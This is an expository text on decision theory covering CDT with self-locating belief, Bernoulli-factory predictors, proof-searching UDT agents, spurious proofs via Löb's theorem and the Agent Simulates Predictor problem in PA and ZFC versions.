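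The policy p = 0.36 is unstable. If p rises slightly above that value, cooperating becomes the better act, and if p falls slightly below it, defecting does. Instability does not rule out p = 0, because the payoff falls as soon as p increases from there.

Researchers have studied this more generally in problems of imperfect recall, in which an agent cannot tell some of its decision points apart. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies CDT permits with Generalised Thirding are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the payoff. These are the points that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum, as some minima and merely local maxima also do. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that at least one permitted policy always exists, but that CDT's estimate of the payoff can be unreasonable for policies far from the one the agent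 expects to follow. Finding the best policy can be hard for any method. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), telling whether some policy reaches a given payoff or all policies fall short of it by a set margin is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently in every case.

EDT applied to whole policies, by contrast, picks out p ≈ 0.88 directly.

### Which dependence functions copies can reproduce

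The three-copy model works because F is a polynomial of the right kind. Write q for 1 − p. A dependence function can come from a fixed number of simulations if and only if one can write the probabilities of both acts as polynomials in p and q without negative coefficients. The original formula for F contains −(4/3)p³, but it can also be written as

F = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²q + (1/2)pq² + (1/6)q³.

A simpler test works when there are two acts. A polynomial qualifies if it is constantly 0, constantly 1, or strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is.

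Cooper and colleagues give 4p(1 − p) as a polynomial that the twin cannot implement by simulating Dorothea. It describes a twin who always defects if Dorothea's policy is deterministic and always cooperates if p = 1/2. If the twin ran N simulations, she would have to defect whenever all N defected, since that is the result when p = 0. But all N also defect with probability 1/2ᴺ when p = 1/2, so she would sometimes defect there too, because N identical acts cannot show for certain whether Dorothea was randomising.

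The second version of the twins' dilemma has a dependence function that isn't a polynomial. Dorothea now takes a medication that, with probability 0.2, makes her choose at random, so if she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's probability of cooperating on each awakening is the square root of that, so she cooperates both times with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), which reaches its maximum of 2.9 if she always intends to cooperate.

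No fixed number of simulations can produce a square root, but a variable number can. In probability theory, a procedure that tosses a coin of unknown bias p as often as it needs and outputs one toss of a coin with bias f(p) is a Bernoulli factory. Mossel and Peres, in *New coins from old*, show that even a fairly simple automaton can do this for √p. For Theodora, the following procedure would work:

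1. She draws a number k, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/8, 3 with probability 1/16, and so on. These are the coefficients in √(1 − x) = 1 − x/2 − x²/8 − x³/16 − …
2. She consults simulations of the medicated Dorothea one at a time, up to k of them, and cooperates as soon as one cooperates.
3. She defects if all k defect.

If x is the probability that the medicated Dorothea defects, Theodora defects with probability x/2 + x²/8 + x³/16 + …, which equals 1 − √(1 − x). She therefore cooperates with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), as required, and consults fewer than ten simulations on average.

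*Nearly optimal Bernoulli factories for linear functions* (2013) gives Keane and O'Brien's condition for when such a procedure exists. The function must be continuous. Unless it is constantly 0 or 1, it also must not reach either value at any p strictly between 0 and 1, or approach either value too quickly as p nears 0 or 1. The square root meets this condition, but 4p(1 − p) does not, because it reaches 1 at p = 1/2.

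### Approximate copies and Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues deal with functions such as the square root differently. If F is continuous, Theodora can run N simulations, note the fraction that cooperate and apply F to that fraction. As N grows, the resulting function comes arbitrarily close to F for every p at once, and the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original. In the medicated version, CDT permits only cooperating with certainty once N is large enough. One can also approximate F by adding tiny ripples to it, but each ripple creates new flat points in the payoff, and in some problems almost any policy is then the limit of policies that CDT permits. The optimal policy has the advantage of being such a limit for every sequence of approximations.

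If F is differentiable, we can avoid the limit by using a model that matches only the value and slope of F at the policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough because CDT considers only single departures from that policy. If the medicated Dorothea expects always to cooperate, the model needs only one simulation per awakening. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea has credence 1/3 in being herself, where cooperating lowers the payoff by 1.6 on average because the medication sometimes overrides her choice. She has credence 2/3 in being one of Theodora's simulations, where cooperating raises the payoff by 3 × 0.949 × 0.422 = 1.2. The overall gain is about 0.27, so CDT permits her policy. This method also works for 4p(1 − p), which is differentiable but has no exact model.

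Generalised Generalised Thirding dispenses with explicit simulations. It describes each part of the world that depends on the agent by a weight ρ and a response τ. If the policy shifts slightly towards an act a, F moves towards τ(a) at ρ times that rate:

F(p + ε(a − p)) = F(p) + ερ(τ(a) − F(p)) + terms negligible for small ε,

where a is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The agent's credence in each position is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times it occurs. For the medicated twins, one valid choice is ρ = 0.8 for Dorothea and ρ = 2 for each of Theodora's awakenings. Dorothea then has credence 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 in being herself, and cooperating gains 1/6 overall, whatever policy she expects to follow. So CDT permits only certain cooperation. In the first version, ρ = 3 for each awakening gives back the credence of 1/7.

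The general theorem is the same as for exact copies. If the dependence functions are differentiable, CDT permits exactly those policies that no small shift would improve to first order.

### Discontinuous predictors and shared coins

These methods all fail if a tiny change in the policy can cause a large change in the prediction. In one example, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow it can infer that the wine is safe, and then CDT recommends drinking.

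Thinking that it might be the predictor doesn't help such an agent. If it were the predictor, its choice would determine whether the wine was poisoned, but the real agent would still not drink, so the choice would make no difference. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief makes CDT permit the best policy here, given two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and expect that copy to be more likely to do whatever the agent does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that could not arise under its policy.

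The same distinction separates the three rules for agents who toss a coin in Newcomb's problem. A predictor can fill the box with probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing by running one copy and filling the box if that copy takes one box. Nozick's rule, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, is discontinuous, and so is the rule that fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least one half. A predictor could try to follow Nozick's rule by running a hundred copies and filling the box only if all of them took one box, but it would still fill the box about 90% of the time for an agent who one-boxes with probability 0.999.

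The copies must also randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take; if the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. With independent coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, for an expected profit of $0.50. If the agent and the simulation share the same coin, they always pick the same box and the agent always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT doesn't permit that policy. Whatever the agent believes about the simulation, at least one box has at least a one-half chance of containing the $3, so paying for that box looks profitable.

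### Copies that exist only in the model

In the twins' story, Theodora is a person who thinks like her sister. The six simulations represent that resemblance, and their number is partly arbitrary. We could equally model her as running four simulations on each awakening and ignoring one. Dorothea's credence in being herself would then be 1/9 instead of 1/7, but CDT would permit the same policies. Because her credence can change while the facts of the story stay the same, it is hard to read as her actual opinion about where she is.

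A related difficulty is that the agent may be able to see which twin she is. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea need only look down. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being in positions where it would ordinarily expect to see something else. They could defend this by arguing that an agent should identify with anything that behaves as it does, but a causal decision theorist who trusts her eyes need not agree. She can say that she is Dorothea, that nothing she does affects Theodora, and that she should defect.

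The method also gives the same answer for predictors that work in different ways. Neal's category predictor is right 77% of the time and contains no copy of anyone. An agent who regards its own choice as evidence about the prediction could describe this predictor by F(p) = 0.23 + 0.54p. A predictor that simulates the agent with probability 0.54 and otherwise tosses a coin has the same dependence function. With Generalised Thirding, CDT would therefore take one box against both, even though Neal's participants know that the predictor only looked up their category. CDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent may treat a statistical resemblance as a chance that it is itself being simulated.

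## Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent

In a story, it can be a matter of judgement whether a predictor is enough like the agent to count as a copy. A world program can settle the matter by calling the agent's own code. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wrote Newcomb's problem this way in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011), using an idea that he and Vladimir Nesov had worked out together. In a lightly rewritten form, the program is:

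```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the predictor fills the box
    if A() == 1:                         # the agent chooses
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

A() is the agent's program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. U() returns the agent's payoff in dollars.

| | Opaque box after the first call | Boxes taken after the second call | U() returns |
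|---|---|---|---|
| A() returns 1 | $1,000,000 | opaque box | 1,000,000 |
| A() returns 2 | $0 | both | 1,000 |

A() is deterministic and takes no input, so it returns the same value both times. The other two payoffs in the original table, $0 and $1,001,000, cannot occur because they would require the two calls to return different values. If the agent is choosing between the two rows that remain, it should take one box. EDT also recommends one box, provided the agent gives each act nonzero probability, since this is the original calculation with R = 1.

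### Which call CDT changes

CDT intervenes on the agent's action, and Soares and Fallenstein explain that this requires a causal graph in which a single node represents the action. U() contains two calls to A(), and nothing in the code determines which of them should be that node. There are at least three ways to proceed:

- **Change the second call only.** The first call keeps whatever value it had, so two-boxing dominates and CDT takes both boxes.
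- **Change both calls.** One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so CDT takes one box.
- **Change one call without knowing which.** With credence 1/2 in each, the agent is in the same position as Neal's simulated participant, and CDT takes one box.

A causal decision theorist could fairly object to changing the algorithm's output in both calls, as FDT does, because the second call has no effect on the first. But changing only the second call assumes that the agent knows it is the one in front of the boxes, and A() receives no input from which it could learn this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a choice about where to draw the boundary around "yourself", since an agent might think that it controls both copies or only its own.

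The same ambiguity arises without any code. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the cases for one-boxing and two-boxing assume different Bayes nets, graphs of how the probabilities of the choice and the prediction depend on each other. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in a forum comment that, if the agent is deterministic, "you could choose X" means that you would have chosen X if you had wanted to. On this reading, the right choice depends on when we imagine the agent's desires changing. If they change just before the choice, the predictor could not have foreseen the change, and the agent should take both boxes. If they change early enough for the predictor to detect the change, the agent should take only one.

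### Choosing by searching for proofs

Suppose A() has the source code of both programs and has to work out what to return. It can't run U(), because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, endlessly. It could replace each call to A() with 1, then with 2, and compare the results, but this works only if every copy of the agent appears in the code under the name A(). The predictor might instead run a differently written program that always gives the same output as A(). Nesov's post *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that U() has no parameters for the agent to set, so the agent has to infer how U()'s output depends on its choice.

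Slepnev had proposed a way to do this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010). The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through all formal proofs up to some maximum length.
2. It collects every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. It returns the a that goes with the largest u.

In Newcomb's problem, the theorems "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" both have short proofs that use only the code of U(). If the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent, the agent also needs a proof that the copy always returns the same output as A(), but nobody has to tell the agent where the copy is.

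If the formal system is sound, implications that are true only because their first half is false cannot make the agent take both boxes. One example is "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000,000,000", which is true if the agent takes one box. Suppose A() returned 2. The largest u on the agent's list would then go with two-boxing, and it would be at least 1,000,000, because the list includes the theorem about one-boxing. Since the system is sound, U() would return that amount. But U() returns only 1,000 when A() returns 2, so A() must return 1. In general, the agent makes the first half of the theorem it acts on true, so it gets the payoff in that theorem.

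Since A() halts, PA can prove what it returns, but a proof that lists every step of the search is too long for the search to find. There also can't be a much shorter proof that A() does not return 2, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. The agent would then take both boxes, contradicting the original proof.

### How a spurious proof misleads an agent

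A small change to the search can make the agent choose the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, in a world where U() returns the amount taken. The agent looks for a proof that "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y" for some x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

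The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which applies to PA and similar systems. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. Let P be "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the $5.
2. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, whatever payoff it mentions.
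4. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this from the code of A() and U().
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. Every step is correct, but the $10 bill looks worthless only because the agent leaves it. Demski and Garrabrant add that further learning or thinking would not correct the error.

An agent of this kind can also lose the $1 million in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it takes one box unless it finds a proof that two-boxing pays more. Let P be "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000, and if A() = 1, then U() = 0". If P is provable, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, which makes P true, so the system proves P by the same argument.

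Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this because it compares all the theorems it has found. A spurious theorem that the $10 bill pays nothing does no harm if the agent has also found the ordinary theorem that it pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 as soon as it finds any proof that the $5 pays more, even if it could also prove that the $10 bill pays $10.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could cause trouble for UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. The agent checks each proof and acts on it if it is valid and shows that some act is best. If the separate program looks only for a proof that the worse act is best, Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one, so checking for validity is not enough to protect the agent.

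This could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying out the $10. The ordinary proof that $10 is better has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches that part of the program. A search that begins with the acts likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the calculation leads to $0 instead, the same search may pick the right act for the wrong reason.

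Giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random ensures that no proof can rule out an act completely. The agent can then compare the average payoff of each act, but in Newcomb's problem the result depends on how the random choices in the two calls are related. Take an agent that nearly always two-boxes. If both calls use the same random number, the box is full on the rare occasions when the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing looks better. If the calls use independent random numbers, the first call has almost certainly returned 2 even when the second returns 1, so the box is empty and two-boxing looks better. Slepnev says that independent randomness leads to "something like CDT", while shared randomness amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Adding randomness therefore brings back the choice between changing one call and changing both.

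### An agent with a halting oracle

The 2010 agent needs a limit on the length of proofs, but the decision problem doesn't determine what that limit should be. Without one, the agent would never finish its search, so it would have to act on whatever proofs it had found so far, which might include a spurious one. Slepnev and Nesov solved this by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program will halt. To learn whether a formal system S proves a statement, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of it would halt. No real computer could answer all such questions, so the result defines good choice but is not a practical method.

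The agent follows three steps:

1. For each act a, it checks whether S proves that A() does not return a. If S does, the agent returns a at once.
2. For each act a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some act has no such payoff, the agent gives up.
3. It returns the act with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step playing "chicken with the universe". Nesov had already formulated this rule, which is meant to stop the agent from proving in advance what it will do.

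Assume that S is sound. The argument that this agent takes one box then goes as follows:

1. S doesn't prove that A() does not return 2. If it did, the agent would return 2 in its first step, and S would have proved a falsehood. For the same reason, S doesn't prove that A() does not return 1.
2. S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" from the code of U() alone.
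3. S proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose it also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". U() cannot return two different numbers, so S could conclude that A() does not return 1, which we have already ruled out.
4. The agent therefore finds exactly the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, returns 1 and gets the million.

S cannot carry out this argument itself, because the argument assumes that S is sound. If S could prove that A() returns 1, it would also prove that A() does not return 2, and the agent would return 2. A stronger system can carry out the argument and prove what the agent does, as ZFC can when S is PA. The agent's choice can be unprovable in PA, even though it is fully determined, only because the agent uses an oracle. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, but it cannot in general prove what the oracle will answer.

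Slepnev's post originally said that an agent acting against a proof in step 1 would make S inconsistent, until a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound. An unsound S can still lead the agent to two-box, even if S is consistent. Let S be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent if PA is, but it proves that it is inconsistent and so that it proves every statement. Suppose also that S correctly describes how the oracle works, and that the agent checks one-boxing first. S then wrongly proves that the agent will find a proof against one-boxing and return 1 in response. It follows in S that A() does not return 2. Because S is consistent, the agent finds no proof against one-boxing, but it does find the proof against two-boxing. It therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the derivation step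 by step.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related procedure that doesn't need a separate first step. It checks the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that PA proves would lead to the outcome being checked. If PA proved that the agent would not follow some policy, it would also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome. The agent would then choose that policy, or another that PA proves leads to the best outcome. But the procedure can fail when it evaluates a program other than the agent. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the world pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". PA proves that the program never returns "medium", and therefore that "medium" would pay 3, so the procedure may report "medium" as the program's best option.

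Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) proves that one class of simple agents, which know the order in which they search for proofs, can guarantee the best choice only by acting against potential spurious proofs.

### What the program keeps and what it drops

In the world program, the prediction is the output of A(), so the predictor is perfectly accurate, as in the strictest versions of the story. The program also keeps the link between choice and prediction, which is the only reason the proof-based agents take one box. Suppose U() instead filled the box by calling an unrelated program C(). Once S had determined what C() returns, it would prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the agent would take both boxes. Neal's category predictor seems closer to this second program.

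The order of events drops out. S would prove the same two theorems if U() asked for the agent's choice first and filled the box afterwards. It would also prove them for a much shorter program:

```
def U():
    return 1000000 if A() == 1 else 1000
```

The program could just as well describe someone openly offering a million dollars for option 1 and a thousand for option 2. That offer involves no predictor, and CDT accepts the million. The proof-based agents treat the offer and Newcomb's problem alike because they consider only which payoff follows from each act. Two-boxers think the order of events makes the two cases crucially different. So the program shows what a theory recommends if only the logical connection matters, but it can't show that two-boxers are wrong to care about causes.

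The program also leaves out the computation needed to make the prediction. The predictor gets the agent's choice from a single function call, even if the agent itself consults a halting oracle. The method is of little use for analyzing a predictor that has to work out the choice with fewer resources than the agent, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Slepnev said in the comments that he and Nesov had no good account of that case.

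### Simulator or special oracle

The call to A() was one answer to an older forum dispute about what the predictor is supposed to be. In *Formalizing Newcomb's* (cousin_it 2009), Slepnev listed four possibilities:

- The predictor sees the choice through a time loop. The choice then causes the prediction, and the agent should take one box.
- The predictor simulates the agent. The agent may be the simulation, so it should again take one box.
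- The predictor scans the agent's brain and works out the choice without simulating it. The agent could then build an identical scanner, learn the prediction and do as it pleased.
- The predictor is a scanner that nobody else could build, such as God, in which case Slepnev thought that no mathematical model was possible.

He concluded that the puzzle disappears once one specifies how the predictor works.

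Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had the third possibility in mind. He thought that anyone with an understandable reason for their choice would be fairly easy to predict without a full simulation, and that a person trying to work out the prediction first was probably doing so to take both boxes. Slepnev objected that no such predictor could be right about an agent who used a second scanner to do the opposite of whatever it predicted. Another commenter suggested that the predictor could refuse to play with such people. Slepnev answered that this would penalise them for how they think, whereas the predictor was supposed to respond only to what they choose. A simpler reply from the same discussion was that a scanner could fail in these cases and still be right 99.9999999% of the time.

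A later proposal replaced the predictor's call to A() with a call to a special oracle that always returns the agent's future choice. The oracle answers only this one question and the agent cannot examine how it works, so it is not a halting oracle. The agent substitutes each possible answer for the oracle's, runs the rest of the world program and picks the act with the best result. It takes one box, and it avoids an infinite regress because it never tries to simulate the oracle. One critic asked how an agent that met the predictor in real life would know to represent it this way. The critic argued that if a person had to write the oracle into the program, that person might already have solved most of the problem for the agent.

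The supporter of the special oracle believed that Yudkowsky also preferred this reading, but Yudkowsky said he had meant a predictor that reasons about the agent's program without fully simulating it. Neither the special oracle nor a call to A() represents such a predictor, because both return the agent's choice without any reasoning that could run out of time or that the agent could work through for itself.

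## Agent Simulates Predictor: the story and its proof-search versions

In April 2010 Gary Drescher, the computer scientist who formulated the transparent-box variant of Newcomb's problem, described a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about it, and the agent can work through that reasoning. Slepnev posted the problem the next year in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name Agent Simulates Predictor. He presented it as a case where agents with a lot of computing power do worse than agents with little.

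### Drescher's argument

The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The predictor does not simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power.
2. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.
3. By running that simulation, the agent can deduce the prediction. One of the two possible predictions therefore has probability 1, and it keeps that probability whichever act the agent considers.
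4. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and will simulate it. It can go through steps 3 and 4 itself, so it deduces that the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. Drescher observes that the agent would be better off with a different decision theory that takes one box here, as long as the predictor can deduce that it does. A program consisting of the single line "return 1" would get the million, because even a weak predictor can tell what that program will do.

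CDT and EDT also take both boxes. CDT would do so even without the simulation. EDT does so because once the agent has run the simulation, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. The problem challenges UDT in particular because UDT's supporters expect it to get the million in cases like this.

Several readers thought UDT would get it. In the transparent variant, UDT leaves the $1,000 behind even though the agent can see what is in both boxes, and simulating the predictor seems to give the agent the same information. One reader's advice was to "one-box fully expecting the box to be empty", since an agent who does this will not find it empty. But UDT disregards only what the agent has observed. Here the agent calculates the prediction from the predictor's source code, and in Dai's version of UDT the agent uses whatever mathematical conclusions it can reach when it evaluates its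 possible outputs.

Another commenter thought the story contradicts itself, because it assumes both that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and that the prediction would be the same whatever the agent chose. The events are consistent, since the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes. But the objection does apply to step 3, the weak point of the argument. The agent can be certain of the prediction without knowing what it would have been if the agent's algorithm had a different output. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed because it lies in the past. UDT is supposed to let it vary with the agent's output, and the agent stops doing this only because it has already calculated the prediction. A third commenter complained that the argument treats the predictor as a rock that doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and then reasons from outside the story that the rock must predict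 two-boxing.

Drescher credited the underlying idea to Wei Dai and others, who had discussed versions of the prisoner's dilemma with the same feature. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a bargaining game that also has this feature, in which the player who can predict the other ends up with less.

### Slepnev's version with two proof searches

Slepnev's formal version replaces the predictor's call to A() with a separate program, P(), that has to reason about A(). The world program is then roughly:

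```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0    # P() predicts by searching for proofs
    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

The agent, like Slepnev's 2010 agent, searches all proofs up to length M and takes the act for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor searches all proofs up to a much smaller length N for a proof of what A() returns, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The predictor has an extra axiom stating that the agent's formal system is consistent.

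With this axiom, the predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes:

1. M is so much larger than N that the agent has room to simulate the predictor's whole search. It therefore finds a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. It follows that the agent proves "if A() = 1, then U() = X" and "if A() = 2, then U() = X + 1,000".
3. Suppose the agent takes one box. It must then have found another theorem, "if A() = 1, then U() = Y", where Y is at least X + 1,000.
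4. U() cannot return both X and Y, so the agent's system proves that A() does not return 1.
5. But if A() does return 1, the agent's system can also prove that it does, by listing the steps of the computation. The system is then inconsistent.
6. By the extra axiom, the system is consistent. So the agent takes both boxes.

This argument is short because it requires neither running the agent nor establishing what X is, so the predictor can find it within its limit. The predictor then predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent proves that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it takes both boxes.

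The same reasoning does not make this agent two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, though one reader worried that it would. Step 1 requires a search long enough to work out what is in the box. If the predictor runs A() itself, the agent would have to trace its own entire search, and it cannot search long enough to do that.

Another reader objected that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair "epistemic advantage". Giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor would not fix this, because it would make both systems inconsistent. Let S be the agent's system and T the predictor's, and suppose each has an axiom stating that the other is consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could verify the proof of a contradiction in S, which would conflict with T's axiom that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too. S can prove this, and it has an axiom that T is consistent, so it proves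 its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The same argument applies to T.

The reader added that without the axiom, the predictor would not find a proof of the agent's choice. Suppose the predictor uses the agent's own system and finds a proof, no longer than N, that A() returns 2. The agent searches much further, so it finds this proof too. The agent then uses it to prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000,000", which follows because the first proof rules out A() = 1. This leads the agent to take one box, so the system has proved a falsehood. A short proof that A() returns 1 would lead to two-boxing in the same way. Therefore, if the system is sound, the predictor finds neither proof.

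Someone replied that arguing over assumptions is unproductive and that it is better to see where they lead. That seems reasonable for a mathematical exercise. But Drescher's story doesn't mention axioms, and in this version the predictor couldn't make its prediction without one.

### The PA and ZFC cases

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the forum user orthonormal, examines two cases that specify each party's advantage over the other. In each case, one party reasons in ZFC but can only check proofs up to length N, while the other reasons in PA, a weaker theory, with no limit on proof length.

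| | Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, proofs of any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

In both cases, the predictor stops at the first proof that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes, and leaves the box empty if there is no proof of either. The agent first searches its proofs for one showing that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it searches them again for $1,000,000, then $1,000 and finally $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof and two-boxes if it never finds one.

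Both cases depend on a lemma about programs with a limited running time. Let B() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that B() finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the statement "B() returns 1 if and only if PA proves that B() returns 1." "Short" means about log N in length, roughly the number of digits in N.

The lemma has two halves. If PA proves that B() returns 1, then B() does return 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if B() returns 1, PA can prove it by listing every step of the computation. That PA proof may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

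A commenter noted that the PA proof is longer than the post had assumed. Describing the memory of a machine that has run for N steps can take about N symbols, so describing it after every step can take about N² symbols. The longer proof doesn't change either case, because the party that reasons in PA has no limit on proof length.

**When the agent trusts the predictor.** The agent is the party with a limited running time, so the lemma applies to A(). ZFC has a short proof that A() returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does, which is also the condition for the predictor to fill the box. The agent's search then goes as follows:

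1. ZFC proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000".
2. The agent first looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000. Suppose it found one for two-boxing. Together with step 1, this would prove that A() does not return 2. But the agent would take both boxes on finding the proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same reasoning rules out a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000.
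3. On its next pass the agent looks for $1,000,000. By the same argument, it finds no proof that two-boxing leads to this amount.
4. It does find the proof that one-boxing does, so it takes one box.

A() halts, so PA proves that it returns 1. The predictor eventually finds that proof and fills the box. All of this assumes that ZFC is consistent.

Like the procedure Soares and Fallenstein describe, this agent checks outcomes from best to worst, so it doesn't need a separate first step of playing chicken.

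**When the agent simulates the predictor.** Now the predictor has the limited running time, so the lemma applies to P(). The predictor can consider both of the predictions it might make:

1. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing. PA then proves that it does, so PA proves that the box is full and that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this on its first pass and takes both boxes.
2. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing. PA then proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing leads to $1,000. If PA also proved that some act led to more, it would follow in PA that the agent does not perform that act, yet the agent would perform it on finding the proof. PA would then be unsound, and ZFC proves that it is sound. So the agent reaches its third pass and takes both boxes.
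3. Either way the agent two-boxes, and ZFC proves this within the predictor's limit.

The predictor therefore leaves the box empty. This is close to Slepnev's argument, which also shows that the agent takes both boxes whatever the box contains. The agent needs a halting oracle here because it must determine that an endless search for a proof would fail.

A companion post, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's and removes the limit N. One party uses a halting oracle for ZFC. The other uses a more powerful oracle for PA supplemented with every true statement of the form "for all n, φ(n)", where a program can check φ(n) for any given n. PA can't prove many of these statements, including its own consistency. ZFC still proves that the supplemented system is sound, and a similar lemma holds for all statements built from ones of this form with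 "and", "or" and "not", including statements about what A() returns. The results are the same as before, so the failure doesn't depend on a particular choice of length limits. The post describes one party as having stronger axioms and the other as having "stronger powers of deduction".

### Search length or axioms

Drescher's agent and predictor differ in computing power. Between the two cases above, the agent and predictor swap both their axioms and their search lengths, so comparing the cases doesn't show which swap costs the agent the million. It helps to change the axioms and the search lengths separately.

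The successful agent, which reasons in ZFC about a predictor that uses PA, gets only $1,000 if the axioms stay the same but the predictor is limited to proofs of modest length and the agent can search far beyond that limit. The agent can then simulate the predictor, so it proves what is in the box and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot foresee this because, as explained earlier, the agent would also find any short proof of its own choice and then act against it. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty by default.

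If the agent's search stays longer than the predictor's and the axioms vary instead, the agent always takes both boxes. But its payoff can depend on what the predictor does when it finds no proof.

| Predictor's axioms | Prediction it can prove | Payoff if the box is empty by default | Payoff if the box is full by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enough to prove the agent's system sound | two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
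| The same as the agent's | none | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Weaker than the agent's | none | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

So the agent's longer search is enough to make it two-box, and the predictor needs stronger axioms to prove that it will. In Drescher's story, the agent likewise two-boxes because it can simulate the predictor, and the predictor correctly works this out. The extra axioms could formalise his unstated assumption that the predictor can rely on the agent to reason well. Without that assurance, a predictor that understood the agent's code could not carry out step 5 of his argument.

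One commenter on Slepnev's post called the problem underspecified because it doesn't state what happens if the predictor finds no proof, which the commenter expected to be the usual result when the agent simulates the predictor. Slepnev's own version doesn't need a rule for that case because he also specifies the agent, and the predictor finds a proof about that agent. For agents in general, the problem needs a default, and a simple one is to fill the box if and only if the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing within its limit. Slepnev thought this was a natural way to complete the problem, but that a proof-based UDT agent would still take both boxes.

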